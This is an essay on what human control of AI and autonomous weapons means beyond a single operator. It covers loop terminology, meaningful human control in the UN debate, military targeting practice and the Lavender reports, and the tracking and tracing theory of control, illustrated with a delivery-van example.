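# What human control of AI systems means beyond a single operator

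## Control as a relation between one operator and one system

Human control of an AI system is the power of people to determine what the system does, and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. People usually picture one person watching, steering or switching off one machine, such as a driver with a hand near the wheel of a partly automated car or an officer at the console of a missile-defence battery. In this single-operator model, control is a relation between one human controller and one technical system, and that relation is assessed while the system is in use.

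The picture of one operator controlling one system leaves out the people who bought the system, set the operator's shifts, and wrote the rules she works under. Whether they also exercise control depends on what "control" means.

### Control, oversight and accountability

Control in the engineering sense does not require a human operator. A control system has a goal, a feedback signal that shows how far the present state is from the goal, and a correction that narrows the gap. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off. Drawing on early control theory, Manheim and Homewood note in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that this works only where the designer knows how the system behaves and gets enough feedback from it. They also mention fuel-injector pumps, which run too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control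 them by building in limits beforehand.

Manheim and Homewood define control by people as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", a definition they borrow from research on company boards. Oversight means supervising a system, or the people who run it, with the authority to question, correct or stop them. Manheim and Homewood treat control as operational, happening before or during use, while oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. Control is meant to prevent failures, and oversight is meant to find them, repair the damage or give people a reason to avoid the next one.

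Oversight can also prevent failures, but only when combined with control. An alarm that alerts a human to odd behaviour is of little use if the human cannot intervene. Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave before its release, may reveal a flaw, but someone still has to fix it.

Manheim and Homewood use a factory example to show that the line between overseeing a system and being part of its control is less clean than it looks. An automated line makes parts, and a human inspector rejects the bad ones. If the system's boundary is drawn around the machines alone, the inspector oversees it from outside, but if the boundary includes her, she is a component of its control, even though the factory itself is the same. Managers choose where the boundary goes, and their choice can affect how they then run the factory. This complicates the single-operator model, which takes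 the boundary around operator and machine as given.

Accountability brings in another party. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his conduct to the forum, which can question him and judge that conduct, and he may face consequences. A parliament, court, audit office or superior can serve as the forum. Publishing information is not enough, because it does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise it. The consequences can be mild. Ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without any formal power to punish.

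Accountability concerns past conduct, but people who expect to answer for what they do tend to adjust it in advance, so accountability is also a form of control. Bovens counts prevention and anticipation among its uses. Not all control involves accountability, however. An order, a regulation or a thermostat directs behaviour without anyone having to explain himself to a forum. A system can therefore be under tight control while no one answers for it, and an official can answer for a system she could not steer.

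### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop if she must approve each action, on the loop if the system acts by default but she can override it, and out of the loop if she can do neither once it is running. People have used on-the-loop control for decades. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, count at least 30 countries with defensive systems that fire automatically at incoming missiles, rockets or planes. Such attacks may leave no time to approve each shot, so operators set the rules of engagement, switch the system on and watch it, ready to switch it off.

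Popular usage is looser. *CNAS Primer on LAWS for UN Delegates* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015) describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, select and engage targets without a human "in the loop". That phrase alone does not distinguish a weapon that a supervisor can still shut off from one that nobody can.

The three terms suggest degrees of distance from the machine, and a well-known scale of automation from 2000 also ranks such arrangements by degree. At level 5 of the scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the step from 5 to 6 is a change in kind. A system that needs approval does nothing until somebody responds, while a system subject to veto acts unless somebody stops it. If the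 officer at the missile battery falls asleep, the battery never fires under an approval rule, but under a veto rule it fires every time the computer suggests it.

This seems right, and it undermines the common assumption that a human in the loop is the stronger safeguard. Someone who clicks "approve" on every item without thinking is part of the decision process and does not oversee it. On Baum and Laux's account, an overseer stands outside the default chain of decisions, ready and able to monitor it and step in, so oversight proper is a demanding kind of on-the-loop role. One person can both work in the loop and oversee it, but she loses some critical distance and runs some risk of automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output.

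A person can also have more than one role with the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, which puts her in the loop for that task. She is on the loop for navigation, because the car picks its own route around traffic unless she overrides it. In an emergency, the car brakes faster than she could react, but if she can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, Baum and Laux still count her as on the loop, in a mode they call anticipatory. In their asynchronous mode, somebody reads the logs every week and changes how the system behaves from then on. Anticipatory and asynchronous control happen away from the moment of use, whereas the single-operator model places control at that moment.

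Researchers use "oversight" and "control" differently. For Baum and Laux, watching a live dashboard with a hand on the switch can count as oversight, whereas Manheim and Homewood call real-time operational intervention control. The disagreement is mostly about words, but lawmakers who write "human oversight" into a statute need to know which of the two they are requiring. Knowing a person's place in the loop also does not settle whether she can do the job. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), human-in-the-loop arrangements involve many technical design decisions and are prone to failures that the human often cannot control.

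### The origin of "meaningful human control"

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". A 2011 doctrine note from his ministry was less firm. It described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensors. Such firing would be entirely legal, according to the note, provided the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

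In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 pointed out that some human always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of human control alone rules out very little. The group instead asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. The operator and those who plan the attack must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

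The phrase caught on quickly, and it was a major theme when states met at the UN in May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, offer reasons for its success with governments: unlike a ban, it left room for some autonomy, people without technical knowledge could understand it, and diplomats could use it without defining "autonomy". Part of its appeal, then, was that nobody had yet said what it meant. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that policymakers still have defining to do. They identify two premises behind the phrase: that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who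 presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, is not in control in a substantive sense.

Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, tried to supply the content. They started from how armed forces already use weapons, because they thought a definition that condemned most existing practice would reveal nothing about autonomy. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had proposed in 2014 that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre answered that nobody has had perfect awareness of a target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They did accept a minimum. Picture a person in a room who presses a button each time a light bulb goes on, and a weapon that fires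 at each press. A human has fired the weapon, and her control over it is far from meaningful. What the button-presser lacks appears in their three components:

1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that the operators have effective control over its use.

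Every item on the list relates to an operator using a weapon at a particular moment. The operator makes the conscious decision when she fires, and the information is what she knows at that point. Testing and training come earlier and involve other people, but they count here for what they allow the operator to do with the weapon.

The motive was accountability. In the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite this as a real example of a malfunction for which perhaps no human is responsible. In a statement to the UN meeting of April 2015, their institute presented the components as a description of control over weapons that are not autonomous, and left open whether states should adopt the concept (CNAS, 2015).

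### What the picture leaves out

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, who in 2021 published a nine-block framework for overseeing autonomous weapons, call this notion of control narrow because it covers only the conditions under which one controller can deal effectively with one device. It leaves out the organisation around the operator, the values at stake and the governance of the whole arrangement. It helps to consider these separately, because a problem with any one of them can defeat control even when the others are in order.

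The organisational omission concerns who assigns tasks, time and training. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. Their job included reading logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and commenting on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found this repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. Mostly the comments made none, because the lecturer reasonably wanted to check their quality before they affected students, and so they went into the assistant only once. The researchers then added a filter for choosing conversations and a way to share comments with colleagues. Both helped, but the tutors still doubted that their work had any impact. Eight tutors on one course do not prove much about oversight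 in general, but these tutors could not have solved the problem through skill or attention, because the course had decided not to keep feeding their comments into the assistant.

The normative omission concerns whose values the system serves. Abbink and colleagues note that automated vehicles can create risks for passengers and other road users alike, and they list non-users and society at large among those whose control may slip. Suppose a trained and attentive driver has her car pass cyclists as closely as the law allows. She decides consciously, she knows the car and the road, and the car does just what she wants. Carried over to traffic, all three of Horowitz and Scharre's components hold. The cyclists have had no say in the matter. (Santoni de Sio's earlier work with Jeroen van den Hoven, which ties control to a system's responsiveness to human reasons, is one attempt to let other people's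 reasons in.)

The institutional omission concerns who sets the mandate and who reviews the result. The best example is in the paper that launched the debate, where Article 36 observed in 2013 that Britain reviewed the legality of new weapons but did not publish the reviews, that it kept its rules of engagement confidential, and that the government, when asked, had not committed to telling parliament before it deployed an autonomous weapon. An operator could meet all three components under those conditions while parliament lacked much of what it needs to act as a forum in Bovens's sense.

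Horowitz and Scharre recognise some of this. They describe air strikes in which lawyers, staff and commanders choose the target and the pilot only carries out the mission. They also describe a squad entering a building, where a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission and each soldier decides whether to shoot. They call each of these decisions meaningful and leave open the level at which control should be exercised. The criticism that their account is too narrow therefore applies more to their three components than to the paper as a whole.

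### Roff's reply

Heather Roff, who developed the concept of meaningful human control with Moyes, rejects the operator-and-machine reading. In *Magnifying human confusion*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law after a Vienna conference on regulating autonomous weapons, she writes that the concept was always about processes and rules that humans create and govern, never about physical control of a weapon. Nobody has had physical control of a weapon after its release, from slings to nuclear missiles. She thinks talk of "the loop" only confuses matters. In her view, insisting that a person fire every weapon can also do harm, because it favours an unguided mortar over a more accurate system only because a person fired the mortar. She is concerned instead with who in a chain of command holds authority and which parts of it they may delegate.

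The founders of the idea of human control considered more than a person at a console. The 2013 requirements covered attack planners as well as operators. In their 2016 paper, Roff and Moyes set out layers of control before, during and after hostilities, from design and training to systems of accountability, and extended accountability to the organisations that produce the technology.

But in the same 2016 paper, Roff and Moyes require human legal judgement to apply to each attack, at the tactical level, so a military cannot meet the requirement by pointing to a general who approved the campaign. Roff and Moyes present design and accountability largely as supports for the commander who decides on each attack. This view of control is much wider than one operator and one machine, and it answers much of the organisational and institutional complaint, but less of the normative one. They mention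 value-sensitive design and worry that military and commercial secrecy will stifle the public discussion it needs, but they do not say whose values should prevail when the people affected by a system disagree with those who command it.

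## Control spread across an organisation's decisions

Roff asks who holds authority along a chain of command. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, examined who decides what in an ordinary air strike. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she argues that any analysis of human control over weapons should centre on targeting practice, and in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), she works through an example. She concludes that control in such a strike is distributed across decisions that several people make at different stages, and that no single decision settles the outcome.

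Her material comes from interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, courses on targeting, and military exercises and war games that she observed and joined. Few people have written about what aircrews do on these missions, so that part of her account rests mostly on the interviews. She offers the mission as a vignette of routine practice, which illustrates how such strikes work but does not establish how common the pattern is.

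### The F-16 mission

A pilot flies an F-16 through heavy rain at night to bomb a military compound. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that steer by GPS to a set of coordinates. This is deliberate targeting, because planners picked the compound in advance. In dynamic targeting, crews attack targets that appear unexpectedly or were not detected in time to plan for.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a target package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to aim at and the weather forecast. It also contains an estimate of the expected harm to civilians and a recommendation of which weapons to use and how many. Here the expected harm is low, provided the crew takes the precautions the planners set. So other people have already decided what to hit, with what, and at what risk to civilians. A pilot on a dynamic mission may know much less. She may be told only which area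 to patrol, and when a target comes up in flight, she may not even learn its type.

The mission then follows a six-step cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding is mostly navigation. The pilot uses preprogrammed coordinates to fly to the zone from which the bomb can reach the compound. Fixing means pointing sensors at the target to identify it. In this weather she typically will not see the compound, so she relies on the aircraft's systems, the bomb's guidance and the approval her superiors gave before take-off. The compound does not move, so she does not need to track it and keeps flying.

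Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already dealt with the "target" step, which covers law, policy, civilian harm and the risk to friendly forces, when the pilot loads the coordinates and the course, angle and speed at which the bomb should strike. Her superiors have also decided who may authorise the release. When the risk to civilians is low, they often let the pilot strike without asking again in flight. This gives her real discretion, but they granted it because they had already judged the case to be easy.

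To engage, the pilot waits for the bomb's computer to suggest the best moment, then presses the release switch, an action aircrews call "pickling". The bomb guides itself down. Afterwards she reports the result, but without a view of the ground she may know little more than whether the bomb hit, and others have to gather further evidence of the damage. She does not collect intelligence about the target or carry out a legal analysis at any step.

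### What follows from the case

States and campaigners at the UN often say that they want to *maintain* human control, which assumes that armed forces already have it, at least over ordinary crewed weapons. Ekelhof starts from this premise and adds that the F-16 pilot, who operates such a weapon, contributes little judgement about whether the compound is a lawful target or how much civilian harm is acceptable. If this mission is under meaningful human control, then most of the control must lie in the organisation, with the people who developed the target, estimated the harm, chose the weapon and set the restrictions. Some of them finished their work before anyone had considered which weapon to use, so the decision to attack was not made at any single moment, such as when the pilot pressed the switch.

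The argument is valid, but its conclusion is conditional, and one can also reason in the opposite direction. If meaningful control requires informed judgement from the person who releases the weapon, the F-16 mission lacks it, and so does much existing practice. Horowitz and Scharre avoided this conclusion by declining to adopt any definition that would condemn most existing military practice. But that was a methodological choice, and it cannot show that existing practice is acceptable.

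Ekelhof also mentions the argument that the pilot does make an informed decision, because she knows the target from her briefing and anticipates what the bomb will do to it. But this argument depends on the planners' work, since nearly everything she knows about the compound comes from what they wrote down.

So the case shows where to look for control, but we may not find it there. A legal adviser who studies the file on the compound and could stop the strike has some control over it, but one who signs forty files in a morning may have very little. Ekelhof allows for this possibility when she asks how a military organisation "can or cannot" ensure control over critical targeting decisions.

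The case also fits the campaigners' position better than it seems to. The F-16 mission could meet all three requirements that Article 36 set out in 2013, which already covered the people who plan an attack. Many people share the judgement, but they are all judging this particular compound.

### Control over a system's whole life

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, extends the account to people who never considered a particular target. Her article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, opens with a fictional strike. A Reaper drone spots enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area, predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and sends its operators a request to fire. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and two seconds later the drone fires anyway, killing six noncombatants.

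Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether that operator had meaningful control, because developers built the drone and a campaign planner authorised it to strike in remote areas. Somebody also chose to let the drone strike unless the operator vetoed it, rather than require the operator's approval first.

The article divides a weapon's life into design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement. In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Trabucco later matched these stages with developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the learning technique, the training data and the interface. Unrepresentative data may lead a weapon to misidentify targets systematically, wherever anyone uses it. Operators may also react differently to an interface that says a target is 95% likely to be an enemy than to one that says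 there is a one-in-twenty chance it is not. International law already requires many states to review the legality of new weapons, and Trabucco argues that they cannot do so without examining such design choices. If lawyers become involved late, engineers will already have settled legal questions through the design.

Commanders decide whether to deploy the system, and they can restrict it to a certain area, period or category of target. They also oversee training, maintenance and testing in the field and, where necessary, a new legal review after a substantial change. Their knowledge is incomplete, because no test programme can anticipate everything an adaptable enemy might do. Operators guide the system, watch it and break off engagements. They become less attentive during long quiet periods, and fast systems act too quickly for them to follow. Trabucco writes that in some ways operators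 have the least control of anyone involved.

This is a convincing account of influence, but it is less clear that all of that influence counts as control. The planners in the F-16 case judged one compound, whereas an engineer who cleans a training set may affect thousands of strikes without knowing about any of them. In the West Point article, Trabucco denies that the stages taken together amount to meaningful control, and in the later one she warns against assuming that control exists where it may not. The practical danger is that the engineers rely on the commanders to restrict the system, the commanders rely on the legal review, and everyone relies on the operator.

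### The demand for control over each attack

Article 36 wanted human control over individual attacks, and Human Rights Watch, as Nathan Wood (2026) quotes it in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, added "not simply overall operations". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, explain why anyone would insist on this. They want a human who can catch a malfunction before it kills civilians, a human whom criminal law can hold responsible, and a human moral agent behind any decision to take a life. They rank the possible arrangements from most to least human control:

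1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini would permit only the first two arrangements, and states would have to agree on any exception. Supervision with the power to abort an attack might be enough for defences that fire only at objects such as incoming shells. Approval might be enough for planned targets, since people have already chosen them and the operator need only confirm that no change since then affects whether the attack is lawful. They rule out the fifth arrangement unless the limits of space and time are so tight that the choice of target can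 be reliably traced to a person.

This scale ranks arrangements by who picks the target. The F-16 mission belongs at the top because people chose the compound, but a pilot above the clouds cannot make the check that Amoroso and Tamburrini expect of an operator who approves a planned target. A mission's place on the scale does not show whether anyone can see the target when the bomb falls.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the Dutch government's "wider loop", the view that commanders can exercise sufficient control at the planning stage, because the situation can change after launch. Their worry is clearest with the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to destroy. The people who launch it may judge the area correctly, but the enemy could then move a radar next to a school. Under this approach, the state would still owe civilians a duty of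 care but would have given up the means of fulfilling it.

Trabucco replies to Article 36's requirements one byone. Trabucco argues that the law of armed conflict already demands adequate information. Requiring a positive human action would count as meaningful control, but it would sacrifice the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Accountability comes after the attack and does not affect how the system performs. The reply about human action identifies a drawback of control but does not refute the requirement. The reply about accountability overlooks its preventive side, which Bovens describes.

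Wood goes further and calls the demand a ban in disguise. He argues that, read strictly, it would outlaw anti-missile defences that often work without a human in or on the loop, and perhaps also munitions that split into several warheads, since nobody controls where each one lands. He points out that in international law an "attack" can be a larger concerted effort and need not mean each strike. These objections apply more to Article 36 than to Amoroso and Tamburrini, who allow for defensive systems.

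Wood proposes that people can control a weapon through limits they set in advance. For example, an anti-tank weapon might recognise tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration but be unable to tell them from heavy farm machinery. The deployer can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night when the farmers are at home. Similarly, a grenade cannot discriminate, so a soldier has to think before throwing one into a building. Wood assumes that deployers act in good faith, and he excludes systems that keep learning after release.

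The two sides disagree about how much may change between the last human judgement and the explosion. That interval is a few seconds for a grenade and can be most of a working day for a Harpy. Wood accepts that precautions must grow with the interval, and Amoroso and Tamburrini accept very tight limits as a substitute for later control, so they disagree mainly about the middle of the range. The British Brimstone missile, which can search for targets inside a box that an operator has drawn, falls in that middle. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that the missile, in effect, picks the target. They add that an earlier version, which worked only in this mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could select targets by laser. This example covers only one air force in one campaign, but it shows a professional user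 taking the stricter view.

### Lavender

Wood's assumption of good faith matters a great deal when policy, rather than the machine, determines how people carry out their review. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as potential targets. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. Staff approved the targets but often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army had reportedly authorised this after a sample check found the system right about 90% of the time. Command policy also set how many civilians a strike could kill, and the reported limit for a junior militant in the first weeks of the war was 15 or 20.

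The army denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently, and that its procedures required a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each one.

If the officers are right, a rule that a human must approve every target would have changed nothing, because a human already did. That person would be at the third level of Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, above the supervisor of a missile-defence battery, but would have had 20 seconds to review each target. Distributed control describes the case better, because the decisions that mattered were made by the commanders who set the tolerated error rate, the time for review and the permitted number of civilian deaths.

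But this also exposes a weakness in the idea of distributed control. In the F-16 case, the pilot could get by with little judgement because other people had examined the compound closely. On the officers' account, nobody did the same for many of the people whom Lavender marked. An organisation can therefore have plenty of control over the pattern of its strikes, as this one did, while hardly anyone exercises judgement about the individual targets. Article 36's insistence on control over individual attacks looks much more sensible here than it does for missile defence.

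On the army's account, analysts did supply that judgement, and the process would look more like the planning of the F-16 strike. Both sides say that people were involved, so an outsider could not settle the matter by showing that a person approved each target. They would need records of how long the reviewers spent on each target, what they looked at and how often they said no.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

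The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state can block a decision. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), thought that the report understated the group's progress but gave states enough to start negotiating a treaty. On 21 November, states instead agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, without committing to binding rules (Jamey Keaten, Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

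The chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, asked states a question close to the dispute about individual attacks. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly and in advance.

The experts' draft of December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025), treated setting limits in advance, Wood's preferred method, as a means of control, but still classed a weapon limited in this way as autonomous. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target without intervention by a human operator, and an operator who only set the target parameters did not take the weapon out of that definition. The duties, however, extended well beyond the operator. States were to run such weapons under a responsible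 chain of command, to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle". The draft also called for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism, so a state could apparently comply without giving anyone the means to switch the weapon off.

States changed the draft before adopting it. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone, according to a United Nations transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference* (2026). In the same meeting, the chair said the final report contains a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, measures against risk at various stages of the life cycle, and provisions on responsibility. The definition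 still depends on the operator. As Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the weapon must be capable of acting "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The report defines the weapons it covers by reference to the operator and organises many of the precautions around the life cycle. States still disagree about how much control it requires at the moment of attack. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct control at every phase of use. Russia wants each state to decide its own forms and methods of control.

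Even the operator is harder to identify than the definition suggests. The December draft referred to a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, while the final report refers only to a combination "operating together". Sari points out that in a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, which part identifies a target and which part validates it may change with circumstances, so it is not always possible to say in advance what the system is. It would then be equally hard to say who is operating it.

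Developers come first in Trabucco's account, but Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, find that the UN framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. They call for continuous legal review of systems that undergo material changes, which would at least have states re-examine the design after a weapon has entered service.

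## Control by the reasons of users, companies and states

Many people influence what a weapon or a car does, but influence alone isn't control, since the weather also affects both. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for control, neither of which mentions an operator. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the people who control it, and somebody involved must understand the system and recognise their own responsibility for its behaviour.

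### From free will to machines

The theory comes from the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that responsibility requires "guidance control", meaning that the process that leads a person to act must respond to reasons and be her own. A process responds to reasons if a strong reason to act differently would, in a good range of circumstances, change what she does. A man with agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs help but be unable to act on that reason to go out. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons well enough, but through a process that is not her own. Someone who knowingly settles a matter by tossing a coin has made the toss her own method, so she is responsible for the result.

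Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with what happens in one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone's software is part of the process that leads to the act, so it must respond to reasons and somebody must own it. They do not defend compatibilism, but it suits their purpose because, if responsibility depended on a special power that only human minds have, handing a decision to a machine might automatically end human responsibility for it.

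Under the tracking condition, a system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. The condition likewise concerns how the system would behave if things were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by checking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon could hit the right targets for reasons unrelated to why its commander chose them. To meet the tracking condition, its behaviour must change if the facts change, for instance if children turn out to be present, and also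 if the commander's reasons change.

Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice when she crashes, but we trace her responsibility back to her decision to drink. With machines, we may trace responsibility to somebody else. For example, a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system also relies on the engineers and mechanics who build and maintain it.

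The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know how limited a weapon is but assume that its commanders will handle the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The group has both kinds of understanding but no single person does, so the weapon fails the condition. This makes more precise the worry that, when control is distributed, everyone in the chain relies on somebody else.

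### Why the system includes roads and laws

For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the system consists of the machine, the people around it and the physical and legal setting in which they use it. They draw the boundary this widely because any of these parts can make the system responsive to reasons. Suppose an automated car cannot deal safely with cyclists. Its engineers can improve it, or the city can build separate lanes so that the car never meets a cyclist. Either change makes the traffic system respond to the reason not to hit cyclists, and with separate lanes the car does not need to recognise a bicycle at all. Wood's proposal to keep an undiscriminating anti-tank weapon away from farmland works the same way.

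This is an attractive feature of the theory, because nobody has to build a car that understands morality. But it also lets a manufacturer count on parts of the system it does not run, such as a cycle lane the city has not yet built.

The tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose. A car can disregard its driver and still satisfy the condition if it responds sufficiently to the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or other people involved. For automated cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require compliance with all traffic rules and some unwritten road conventions, but possibly not with a driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. They accept that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral judgement. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a car and still disagree about whether it is under control.

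### The proximity scale

In 1985, the traffic psychologist John Michon proposed a narrower account of control over a car. He divided driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (overtaking or changing lanes) and operational control (steering and braking), with the higher levels constraining the lower ones. On a natural reading, a driver controls the car to the extent that it responds to her at any of these levels. This standard is so undemanding that someone who types in a destination and falls asleep still has strategic control, and software that steers has operational control, although nobody can hold software responsible. Michon's levels also contain only the driver's own tasks, so they leave out cyclists and the city.

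Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio kept the idea of levels but extended it beyond the driver. Their proximity scale orders human reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour. Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes their example of a car that steers right. The driver intends to leave the motorway, and she wants to go home, to be rested tomorrow and to do well in her job. Each of these reasons explains the turn. Nearer reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the behaviour, and more distant reasons influence the behaviour through them. The scale gives only the order of the reasons, so a Mars rover driver's intention to avoid a crater is still nearer to the rover's behaviour than the mission plan is, even though the rover responds to her from Earth after a delay of about 14 minutes.

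Beyond the individual's plans lie the reasons of organisations and finally the norms of a society. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that a company, a society or a state can be a controller, even though none of them ever touches the wheel. A government expresses its reasons in laws, and if the car's behaviour varies with those laws, then the government has some control over the car. (This assumes that a company or state is the kind of thing that can have reasons, which philosophers dispute.)

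### A delivery van under two rules

A system that responds to many people's reasons needs some way to choose among them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple algorithm, which Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, also discusses:

1. Respond to a nearer reason only if it conflicts with no more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the nearest.

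A delivery van, for example, may have software that can override the pedals. The driver is behind on her round and wants to drive at 45 km/h. Her company's schedule requires the last parcel to arrive by six, and the city limits the street to 30 km/h. Her intention is the nearest reason, the schedule comes next and the speed limit is the most distant.

The rules work well if she can still finish by six at 30 km/h. Her wish to drive at 45 conflicts with the limit, so the rules exclude it. The schedule is then the nearest reason left and doesn't conflict with any more distant one, so the van continues the round at a legal speed. If she prefers a side street that takes no longer, no more distant reason conflicts with her preference, and the van takes that street.

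The driver may want to stop for twenty minutes to phone her daughter, which would make the round late. The city has no objection, but the company's schedule is a more distant reason than her wish, so the van keeps going. The rules that protect pedestrians from the driver also let the schedule override her break, unless an even more distant reason, such as a labour law, protects it.

An impossible schedule causes a different problem. Suppose the company's deadline requires 45 km/h, and the driver has accepted that she will be late and wants to drive at a lawful 28 km/h. Her intention drops out because it conflicts with the schedule, and the schedule drops out because it conflicts with the speed limit. Only the limit is left, and the van could obey it by standing still. The rules should instead start with the most distant reason, work inwards, and keep each reason only if it conflicts with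 none already kept. This keeps the limit, drops the schedule and keeps the driver's intention, so the van does 28 km/h. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present their algorithm as an illustration and say that others are possible, including ones that favour individual freedom, so this flaw is a weak objection to the theory.

Other failures would remain even if the software checked the reasons in a different order. An ambulance comes up behind the van at a red light. Traffic law requires the driver to make way, but it also forbids her to cross the line, which is the only way to do so. Both duties come from the same legislature and are about equally distant from the steering wheel, and neither excludes the other. Legislators can solve such problems by writing an exception, but they must then weigh the patient's need against the danger at the junction, and distance from the steering wheel has no bearing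 on that comparison.

The most distant reason may also be unjust. Suppose the city bans deliveries to a district because of its residents' ethnicity. The driver and her company both want to deliver, but the city's order is the most distant reason, so the van turns back.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses an undiscriminating weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, and she is clearly to blame. On this view, the van is under control and the city is using it to do wrong. The view is consistent, but it means that a finding of "meaningful human control" should not reassure anyone in the district.

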